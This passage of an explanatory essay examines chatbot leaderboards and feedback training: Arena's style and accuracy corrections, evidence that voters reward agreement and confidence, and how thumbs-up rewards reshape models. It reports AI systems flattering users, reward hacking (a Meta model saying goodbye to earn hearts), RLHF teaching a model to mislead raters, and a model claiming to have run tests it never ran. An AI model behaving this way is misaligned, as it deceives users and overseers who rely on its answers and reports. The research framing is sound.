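Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, fell from first to fourth with all three corrections. Correcting for length alone produced the same drop. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Another OpenAI model, o3, often answered in plain text without Markdown. It rose from ninth to fifth when Scale corrected for formatting alone, but returned to ninth with all three corrections. A company comparing o3 with its rivals could reach different conclusions depending on which corrections Scale applied.

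### When the longer answer is the better one

All these results come from ordinary use, where nobody randomized answer length, so longer answers may also differ in quality. LMSYS warned about this in its original post, using the example of a reasoning question. A model that explains its steps writes a longer answer and is probably also more likely to get it right.

The same can happen with the email to the landlord. The 600-token version may win because it sets a deadline for the repair and asks for a written reply, which make it both longer and better. The regression controls for length but doesn't measure usefulness, so it attributes part of the win to length and lowers the model's score, even though the tenant had good reason to prefer the additions.

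Style control limits this damage because all models share one length coefficient, so it subtracts the average benefit of extra length from every model's score. A model keeps some of the benefit if its extra sentences are more useful than average, but loses more than it gained if they are padding. The correction therefore favours models that use the space well, although it is a poor estimate of how much any one model gained from length.

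Correcting for loading time is riskier. Several of Anthropic's models came in two versions on Showdown, one of which worked through the problem at length before answering. This "thinking" version is slower, and Scale found that it did better on difficult prompts, but not consistently on easy ones. When Scale corrected for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. The correction may have removed some of the improvement that came from thinking longer.

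It isn't clear how waiting affects votes. Caoui found that, among models with similar scores on standard tests, those that reason before answering were less popular on Arena, and attributed this to people's dislike of slow responses. Scale, however, found that slow responses tended to win. Scale's evidence is more direct because it measured loading times, which Caoui's data lack, but neither study deliberately slowed answers to see how people would react.

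The opposite error occurs when the regression omits something that sways voters. When LMSYS ran the regression with formatting alone, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so nearly three quarters of the apparent effect of lists came from length, or from something correlated with length. If no included variable absorbs an omitted effect, it stays in the scores of the models that produce it. Until April 2025, the regression had no variable for cheerfulness, so any votes that models won by being cheerful counted toward their measured strength, except where cheerfulness coincided with length or formatting.

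Tastes also differ by task. Caoui estimates that complex language helps an answer in mathematics and coding but usually hurts it in practical advice, and that bold text, tables and lists help most when people want information or guidance. A single coefficient for all text battles averages over these differences, so it will remove too much of the style effect in some kinds of conversation and too little in others. This problem led Arena to treat search separately.

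### One model at three lengths

A more direct check is to change the length of one model's answers and see whether its corrected score stays the same. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this for an automated test in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and an AI judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Here the judge and the baseline were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had the judge compare GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers with those it wrote when told to be as concise as possible, and then with those it wrote when told to give as much detail as possible.

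| Instruction to the model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction reduced the swing from 41 percentage points to 10. Most of the remaining swing comes from the concise answers' lower win rate. This lower rate may reflect bias the correction missed, or the short answers may have left out useful information.

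The correction resembles Arena's. A regression predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero, which gives the predicted win rate if both answers had been equally long. Their length term levels off as the gap grows, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. Arena uses the proportional difference in length, and Scale's Showdown uses the difference in tokens. On Showdown, going from 2,000 to 2,200 tokens therefore counts as much as going from 200 to 400, while on Arena it counts for far less. Readers probably respond more as Arena assumes, but none of the three groups shows that its formula is right.

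The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement could still be chance (p = 0.07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still reflected its voters' preference for longer answers. Agreement probably improved because the AI judge had favored long answers even more than people did. The closer agreement therefore shows that the correction made the judge more like Arena's voters, but not that the judge measures quality.

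Dubois and colleagues also found that the correction created a new way to cheat. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. Because the bad answers were all short and the good ones were not, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The researchers then added a penalty that limits how much length can explain, which lowered the figure to 12.2%, still over three times the uncorrected result. Arena is less exposed to this trick because all its models share one length coefficient, and a single developer's answers have little influence on it. AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model.

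### Bias or quality

The case for leaving style in the scores is that it affects how easily people can use the answers. Someone restarting a boiler will manage better with numbered steps than with the same facts in one dense paragraph, and headings help readers find the relevant part of a long answer. A developer that trains its model to write this way has made a better product, and a ranking that subtracts the benefit understates its quality.

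Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Caoui estimates that it rose by 38 to 54% per user, or roughly $37 to $53 a month, between July 2024 and July 2025 as new chatbots appeared. Smarter models account for 61% of the average user's gain and 71% of the gain in coding. In practical advice, tone, readability and formatting account for 44 to 47% of the gain. If these estimates are right, style accounts for a large part of what ordinary users gained that year.

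However, Caoui infers the benefits from the votes, and so assumes the disputed claim that people benefit from the answers they vote for. A person who votes for an email because it looks thorough, and later finds that it misstates the law, still counts as having benefited. The estimates therefore measure how much voters like good presentation, but not whether it helped anyone. Arena's voters also don't pay for the extra words, while a business that pays a developer by the token does.

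The dispute arises partly because the two scores measure different things. The uncorrected score shows which model people prefer as its developer made it, while the corrected score estimates which they would prefer if both answers had the same length and formatting. Arena's founders told Latent Space that the same method could adjust for a model's price or size, to show which models do well for what they cost. Adjusting for length doesn't show that voters were wrong to care about it, just as adjusting for price wouldn't show that a low price is a bias.

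Which score is more useful depends on how easily the user can change the style. Caoui argues that developers largely fix style during training and that instructions to the model have limited influence. That may be true of tone and personality, but length is easier to change. In the AlpacaEval experiment, a one-sentence instruction moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. A company that will tell its chatbot to keep answers short has little reason to care how a model ranks on its longer default answers. Someone who types a question into a chat app gets the developer's style and might reasonably prefer the uncorrected ranking.

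### Features without a column

Developers can learn from Arena's method which features it corrects for, and there is some evidence that they respond to such incentives. When Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length, the models that fell most were open models whose makers had trained them further on preference ratings. One dropped eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The researchers thought this was consistent with developers exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers, though the same training could have lengthened answers without anyone intending it.

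Under style control, a developer can raise its score by shortening its answers, as long as it loses fewer votes than the average effect of length predicts. This incentive is good for users who dislike padding. But the developer can also try to win votes with features outside the original four, such as tables. In Caoui's data, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini included a table in roughly 30 to 40% of their answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24%, while Anthropic's models rarely used them. Any votes that tables win beyond the effect of the length they add still count toward the score. Tone is another feature developers could use, and the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% in 2024 to 18% in 2025.

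Even so, these figures do not show developers moving away from the features that Arena corrects for. Length, bold text and bullet points, which style control covered from August 2024, grew much faster than positive tone. Style control was also optional for at least part of that time, so a developer that cared about the headline ranking had little reason to adapt. Developers may have been giving customers what those customers seemed to like.

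Arena keeps the conversations, so when it suspects that another feature sways votes, it can also count that feature in old battles, add it as a variable and recalculate the scores, as it did with emoji. This works well for anything a program can count. Classifying tone already required a second AI model. Correcting for whether an answer sounds confident or agrees with the user is harder still, because a good answer will often do both.

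## Whether voters reward agreement and confidence over accuracy

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks Arena whether they can stop paying rent until the landlord fixes it. One model says they have every right to. The other warns that withholding rent is illegal where they live and could get them evicted. The warning is correct, but the tenant votes for the first answer. The recorded vote would be the same whether the tenant wanted to hear yes, trusted the answer that sounded surer, or didn't know the law.

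These explanations rest on different evidence and need different remedies, though critics of crowd voting tend to treat them as a single complaint. Checking facts would help a tenant who doesn't know the law. It wouldn't help with an answer that assures the tenant they were right to shout at the landlord, because nobody can look that up.

### Agreement in the voting data

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues examined whether people reward this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which paid workers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed, such as whether one was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then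 used a regression to estimate which differences predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, although no single feature had a large effect.

Users are often right, however, so someone who picks the answer that agrees with the user may be picking it because it is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) argues that a real preference for flattery should be clearest when the user's claim is wrong or unsupported. The paper tests this on three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used and a set of Arena votes. Preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable than rejected ones. The preference for validation was stronger in some cases, such as conversations low in openness, and depended on the mix of claims, users and instructions to raters.

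That is the most direct evidence about Arena's own voters, and it counts against the idea that they generally vote for flattery. But an average over all battles could hide a strong preference for flattery in a few kinds of conversation. Someone describing a fight with their sister has expressed an opinion that a model can agree with, while someone asking for help with a Python error usually hasn't.

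### Experiments on personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of them on average.

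The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such disputes and read an answer that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were when the answer took the participant's side.

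| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

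People gave better ratings to answers that made them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in their dispute, 75% of those given the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given the supportive one. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

The first experiment also checked whether people were just responding to a friendly manner, by making some answers warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no clear difference to the quality ratings, but taking the participant's side did. In the second experiment, participants rated an answer higher if they thought a person had written it, yet a supportive answer changed their view of the dispute about as much when they thought an AI had written it.

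These experiments resemble thumbs-up ratings more closely than Arena battles, because each participant saw only one kind of answer. An Arena voter who sees a flattering answer next to a critical one may notice the flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, partly because participants often read attempts at neutrality as mild approval. The results could therefore mean that people like to hear they are right, that they dislike hearing they are wrong, or both.

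### How much flattery people want

Later experiments suggest that the dislike of criticism accounts for a good part of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of one OpenAI model by changing its instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the last had no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the versions behaved very differently:

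| Version | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Without that pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, each with one of the four versions. Those who used the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for those who used the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. They also found it less respectful and trusted it less. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. The ordinary version was already very agreeable, which may also explain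 the result. On three tests it sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

These results don't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and the factual test involved no human raters. The instructions also changed the models' manner, not just their willingness to disagree. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the model's feedback. The accuracy-first version led people to add more words, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails, so participants who disliked that version were not obviously rejecting better help.

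Flattery can also reduce trust. For *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people read accounts of conflicts at work or at home, each followed by an answer at one of five levels: critical, neutral, mildly supportive and two degrees of sycophancy. Across 1,003 valid questionnaires, trust and perceived competence rose from the critical answers to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell for the sycophantic ones. Participants also recognised the flattery. The main exception was in personal relationships, where the most effusive answers seemed warmer again.

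This result may differ from that of the experiments on Reddit disputes because the sycophantic answers were different. Yu and Rau's answers praised the user heavily. In the earlier experiments, the model endorsed what the person had done, sometimes in quite neutral language, and participants took that for objectivity. People may trust a model less when it flatters them openly and more when it quietly endorses what they did. If so, voters penalize sycophancy only when they notice it.

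Some of people's apparent preference for agreement is actually a preference for courtesy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested rewrites that engaged more openly with the other person's view (were more "receptive") but kept the original conclusion. People rated which version they would rather have as personal advice, from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite). The average was 0.99 when a person had written the original, but only 0.20 when a model had. The models' answers were already much more receptive, which may explain why rewriting them helped so little.

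*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Most people who were offered a choice of response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. By the end of a three-week study, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. Arena users vote too early for their votes to reflect an effect like that.

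Telling users that a chatbot is sycophantic may not protect them from its influence. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a warning changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

On a leaderboard, a little more flattery probably wins few votes because today's models are already polite and agreeable. But a model probably loses some votes if it tells people plainly when they are wrong, at least on personal questions.

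### Answers that sound sure

The evidence on confidence is thinner. The main experiment is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo. They had models write some answers more assertively and others less so, then asked paid workers to check the answers for particular kinds of error, including factual ones. Compared with more careful expert checks, the workers missed more of the factual errors when the answer was assertive. They also gave factual errors too little weight in their overall scores.

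People have good reason to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. A plumber who hesitates over a boiler probably knows less about it than one who doesn't. But this sign is only useful if speakers become less confident when they know less, and a language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. A tenant who reads "you have every right to" can't tell from the tone whether the model has any basis for saying so.

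Evidence from Arena consists mostly of anecdotes. Surge AI describes a battle in which one answer claimed that a round nine-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The other answer correctly said that they hold different amounts. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117, so at the same depth the rectangular pan holds over 80% more. The wrong answer won, which Surge attributes to it looking more confident. Surge may be right, but nobody asked the voter, who could have preferred the answer's length or layout, or wanted to hear that the pan they owned would do.

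Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells expert data labelling to AI developers, and free votes from the public compete with that. Sacra's *Surge gains from independence and quality* attributes Surge AI's success partly to tightly managed expert workflows. The pan example is still easy to verify, and a vote for the wrong answer was a bad vote regardless of Surge AI's interest.

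None of Arena's published corrections measures how confident an answer sounds. The tone classifier that LMArena used comes closest, but it sorts answers from cheerful to dismissive, and either kind can sound confident.

### Errors that voters miss

The evidence that people overlook mistakes is much stronger. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct. They then trained the model to win more human approval and repeated the test. Approval rose, but the model did not get better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The training had made the errors more convincing, which suggests that raters can become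 less reliable as developers train models to please them.

In the 2024 fact-checking study by Chiang and colleagues, the crowd agreed with experts about three quarters of the time, but this is weaker evidence that Arena's voters judge well than it appears. GPT-4-Turbo took part in all 160 battles, and the experts preferred it in 82 to 90% of cases. Leaving ties aside, someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have matched the experts more often than the crowd did.

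Agreement with experts is therefore a poor test of voters when one model is so much stronger. It is better to compare the crowd's agreement with experts to how often the experts agreed with each other. In battles against Llama-2-13B, the crowd agreed with the experts clearly less often than they agreed with each other. In battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the crowd agreed with one expert more often than the two experts agreed with each other, and with the other expert less often. With so few battles, differences of several points could be due to chance.

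Surge AI's result is much worse for Arena. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge would have disagreed with about half of the votes if they had been random, so taken literally, the figure means that voters do no better than chance at picking the better answer. That is hard to reconcile with a ranking that reliably separates strong models from weak ones. The figure would be less surprising if Surge had reviewed battles between closely matched models, or if it had counted a vote as wrong whenever its reviewers thought the two answers were equally good. But Surge doesn't describe its reviewers or how it selected the votes, so the 52% is not a usable estimate of Arena's error rate.

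Neither study comes from a disinterested party, and the people who built Arena wrote the first. A university group could settle the disagreement between the studies fairly cheaply by drawing a random sample of recent battles between leading models, giving each battle to several experts who don't know how the crowd voted, and publishing how often the experts agree with each other.

Replacing the voters with an AI judge would not obviously help. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 76 to 81% of the time, about as often as the crowd did. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges are also biased toward their own answers, choosing them 70% more often than people do.

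### How Arena checks claims

Arena has since used AI for a narrower task, checking the accuracy of models' claims. In July 2026 it introduced a version of its text and search rankings that combines these checks with votes. Users have to switch this version on, so the default rankings still use votes without the accuracy check.

Arena first draws a random sample of battles. Software splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. It would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "the current president is doing a good job." Search agents, AI systems that look for evidence online, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims whose accuracy it has already established, so that about 80% of the claims given an 80% probability should be true.

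The next step is to average the probabilities for each answer and turn the difference into a result. If the averages for answers A and B are $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$, A's share of the win is

$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\bar p_A-\bar p_B)/T}}$$

*T* is a constant that controls how much a given difference in accuracy counts. Arena chose it so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. If the tenant's two answers average 0.95 and 0.80, and *T* is 0.15, the more accurate answer gets 73% of the win and the other gets 27%. Equal averages produce a tie.

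An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. If neither answer makes checkable claims, the battle doesn't count towards accuracy. A model could therefore do well on accuracy by saying almost nothing, and Arena relies on human voters to penalise such answers.

Finally, Arena fits one score per model to both kinds of result. The votes and the accuracy results each have their own Bradley-Terry loss *L*, which measures how badly a set of scores β explains them. Apart from a small technical penalty, Arena looks for the scores that minimise

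$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(\beta)+w\,L_{\text{accuracy}}(\beta)$$

The weight *w* on accuracy is 25%. As a rough guide, a model that leads a rival by 40 points on votes and trails it by 40 on accuracy would keep a lead of about 20. Arena chose 25% to make it very hard for either an inaccurate model or an accurate but unhelpful one to reach first place.

The accuracy ranking uses separate evidence of mistakes, whereas style control uses only the votes and the appearance of the answers. But that evidence is expensive to collect. Arena had checked about 130,000 text battles at launch, compared with more than nine million votes behind the text ranking in late 2026, and it warns that the margins of error tend to widen as accuracy gets more weight.

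### Which models moved

At launch, Arena had checked more than two million claims. Text answers contained about five checkable claims on average, and 87% of claims were true, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Many of the false claims may be trivial, because the checking is "very pedantic", according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). Accuracy was highest in mathematics and lowest in legal and government questions.

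Arena plotted each model's score as the weight on accuracy rose from zero to 100%. The main movements were:

| Developer | Direction as accuracy counts for more |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | Up or flat |
| xAI (Grok) | Up or flat |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Down or flat |
| Google (Gemini) | Down or flat |
| Meta (muse-spark-1.1) | Down heavily |
| Baidu (ernie-5.1) | Down heavily |

Most open models also fell. Newer releases were not always more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025, and Grok became much less accurate with version 4.1 before recovering. Human preference scores rose at nearly every developer over the same period, but only OpenAI's accuracy also improved steadily. These results predate Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader of the November 2026 table, so they don't show how it would score.

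Most of the models at the top of the vote-based ranking lost points as accuracy gained weight. Much of this drop would happen with any second measure that is only loosely related to the first. If a school ranks its pupils by their mathematics marks and then adds marks for singing, most of the top mathematicians will fall, because few of them are also the best singers. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the models reached the top by making things up.

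Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and accuracy scores. Voters as a group therefore do not seem to favour inaccurate models but, more importantly, a buyer learns little about a model's accuracy from its place in the ordinary ranking. The correlation is weak partly for a harmless reason, which is that voters rightly reject answers that give no information, even though those answers contain no false claims. Long answers can also attract votes despite errors, since each extra fact can make an answer look more thorough while giving it another chance to be wrong.

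A correlation across models also can't show how voters chose in individual battles. Arena could test this more directly by taking the battles, among the 130,000 it checked, in which one answer was clearly more accurate, matching them for length and formatting, and counting how often the more accurate answer won. A win rate near 50% would mean that voters hardly noticed accuracy, and one well below 50% would mean that something about inaccurate answers attracted them.

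### What fact-checking leaves out

The method averages over claims, so it gives each one the same weight. An answer to the tenant with nine correct statements about boilers and one false statement that withholding rent is legal would score well for accuracy, even though the false statement could lead to the tenant's eviction. A developer could also raise a model's average by adding safe, obvious facts to its answers. Human voters might penalise the padding, but they also tend to like long answers.

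The check covers only what an answer claims, so it doesn't penalize an answer for leaving out the risk of eviction. It also misses false statements about the conversation itself. Arena gives the example of a model that says it ran all the tests on a program when it ran none. That claim can't be checked against any website, but whether it is true matters a great deal to a company that uses a model to write software.

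The adjustment also does not correct for most of the sycophancy in the experiments on personal conflicts, because a search agent cannot check a statement like "You did what was right for you." A model could tell every user that they were in the right and lose nothing under the new ranking, as long as it got facts such as dates and statutes correct.

Another of Arena's experiments might help show why voters choose wrong answers. In February 2026, Arena (2026) began testing a button that lets users fact-check a model's response. Arena could offer the button to a random half of voters before they chose, then compare their votes with those of the other half. A tenant who stopped voting for "you have every right to" after learning that it is false would have missed the error before, while one who still voted for it would have wanted something other than accuracy.

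## How thumbs-up ratings change a model that is trained on them

Thumbs-up ratings can change a chatbot itself, because its developer may train the next version to earn more of them, whereas a vote on Arena changes a score in a public table. If enough tenants give a thumbs-up to "you have every right to stop paying rent", the next version becomes more likely to tell other tenants the same thing. How much more likely depends on who gives the ratings and how heavily the developer weighs them against its other goals for the model.

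### Who clicks, and on what

Very few people rate an assistant's messages. Meta has published unusually detailed figures for its assistant, Meta AI, where users can press and hold on a message to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand received a heart. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them as they said goodbye.

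The team built a reward model by training a small language model to predict which messages had hearts. They used a million of the assistant's messages, each labelled 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. Hearts were rare, so they oversampled the messages that had them until these made up a tenth of the examples. A missing heart counts against a message whatever the reason, so a tenant who copies the email and sends it straight away looks the same in this data as one who closes the app dissatisfied.

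Predictably, the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely respond positively to them, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues tried filtering unsafe examples out of the data, but this barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the reward model.

Another Meta team found further distortions in chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but give one to the final answer. A reward model trained on those clicks prefers a wordy answer over a clarifying question. This would serve the tenant badly, since the right to withhold rent depends on where they live and a good assistant would ask. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where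 pleasantries are common, so the reward model learned to favour flattery. It also gave too much weight to how happy the user already seemed and too little to the quality of the latest message.

Nie and colleagues concluded that predictions of users' clicks were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used the predictions only as an extra score for choosing which of several answers to train on.

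### How a small weight changes behaviour

Clicks can change a model noticeably even when they make up only a small part of its reward. The standard mathematical description of this kind of training, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also uses, has the developer maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Take two possible answers to the tenant, one that agrees and one that warns about eviction. The best result under that rule satisfies

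$$\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{warn})}=\frac{P_0(\text{agree})}{P_0(\text{warn})}\;e^{(R_{\text{agree}}-R_{\text{warn}})/\beta}$$

*P*₀ is an answer's probability before training, *R* is its combined reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. With a smaller β, the rewards change the model more.

Suppose the developer's main reward signal scores the warning one point above the agreeing answer, while a signal built from clicks scores the agreeing answer two points above the warning. The model agrees 30% of the time before training, and β is 0.5. If the clicks get weight *w* and the main signal gets 1 − *w*, the model ends up as follows:

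| Weight on clicks | Combined lead of the warning | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 points | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 points | 16% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 points | 39% |

At a weight of 0.2, the combined reward is still higher for the correct answer, yet the model gives the wrong one three times as often as it would without the clicks. A developer who only checked which answer scored higher overall would miss this. The numbers are made up, and real training may stop well short of the ideal result, but a signal can do damage without changing which answer scores higher.

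### Three weights on the same model

Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of a large Llama model that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, then randomly assigned real users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
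| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model trained on expert ratings. At one heart per thousand messages, the 28% gain is about 280 extra hearts per million. The smaller gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to nearly 19%.

The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Answer length changed by no more than 2%, so a correction for length like Arena's would not have detected the change. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to earn a heart, and the most heavily trained version began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking. It answered one user's gibberish with repeated goodbyes.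 Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

The version of the model that gained 28% in hearts lost 16% on helpfulness, and safety scores slipped in both heart-trained versions. Han and colleagues are therefore generous when they write in their summary that hearts rose by up to 28% while the model stayed helpful and safe. They preferred the version with the lower weight.

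Optimizing a model too hard for predicted approval can fail to please users. Nie and colleagues describe a twelfth version of their character model that had a predicted win rate of 70.7% against its predecessor, based on a reward model built on users' conversations. The rate was 43.7% with a second reward model, built on conversations with internal testers. In an A/B test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

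### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI, its April update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company had long used less directly to shape ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model remembered past conversations and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

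Several candidate versions reached A/B tests. One of them, known inside the company as HH, stood out, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, learned from employees. By then OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it measured | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | None of them tracked sycophancy |
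| Safety tests | Mainly harm that malicious users could cause, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide | Flattering an ordinary user did not count as a failure |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |
| A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users liked the new version |

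The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had a reason to hesitate but launched because users in the test had responded well.

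The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one user jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which worried OpenAI more than the compliments did. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

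The A/B test misled OpenAI more than any other check, and it was not independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks and then judged it partly by whether it earned them. A good result meant that the training had worked, but OpenAI could not tell from it whether more clicks meant better answers.

It is less clear why the update drew public complaints when test users had liked it. Most test users probably saw a few pleasant answers each, while the public could share screenshots of the worst ones. It is also possible that most people still liked the update and a minority complained loudly. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes the click rates after launch, so outsiders can't tell.

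OpenAI called the clicks one likely contributor among several, which is less certain than many retellings suggest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's accounts don't include how heavily it weighted each signal or a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the clicks. Meta's experiment included such a comparison and found a similar shift in tone, which makes OpenAI's explanation more believable.

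### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already said that the assistant exists to help users, not flatter them, as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence against the launch is its testers' judgment. It planned an optional trial phase for users who want to comment before a release, and promised to announce even subtle updates. The commitment to let testers overrule the metrics addresses the decision that went wrong in April. It is also the hardest to keep, because OpenAI would have to act on a tester's unease despite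 data showing that users are happier.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. An A/B test compares a new model with the current one, so if the current one already flatters people, a slightly more flattering successor looks like a small change. Over many updates, a developer could make a model much more flattering without seeing a large change in any single test.

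### Training on users who reward bad advice

Months before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown that training a model on user ratings could produce behavior worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. They repeatedly let the model chat with these users, collected the ratings, and trained it on them.

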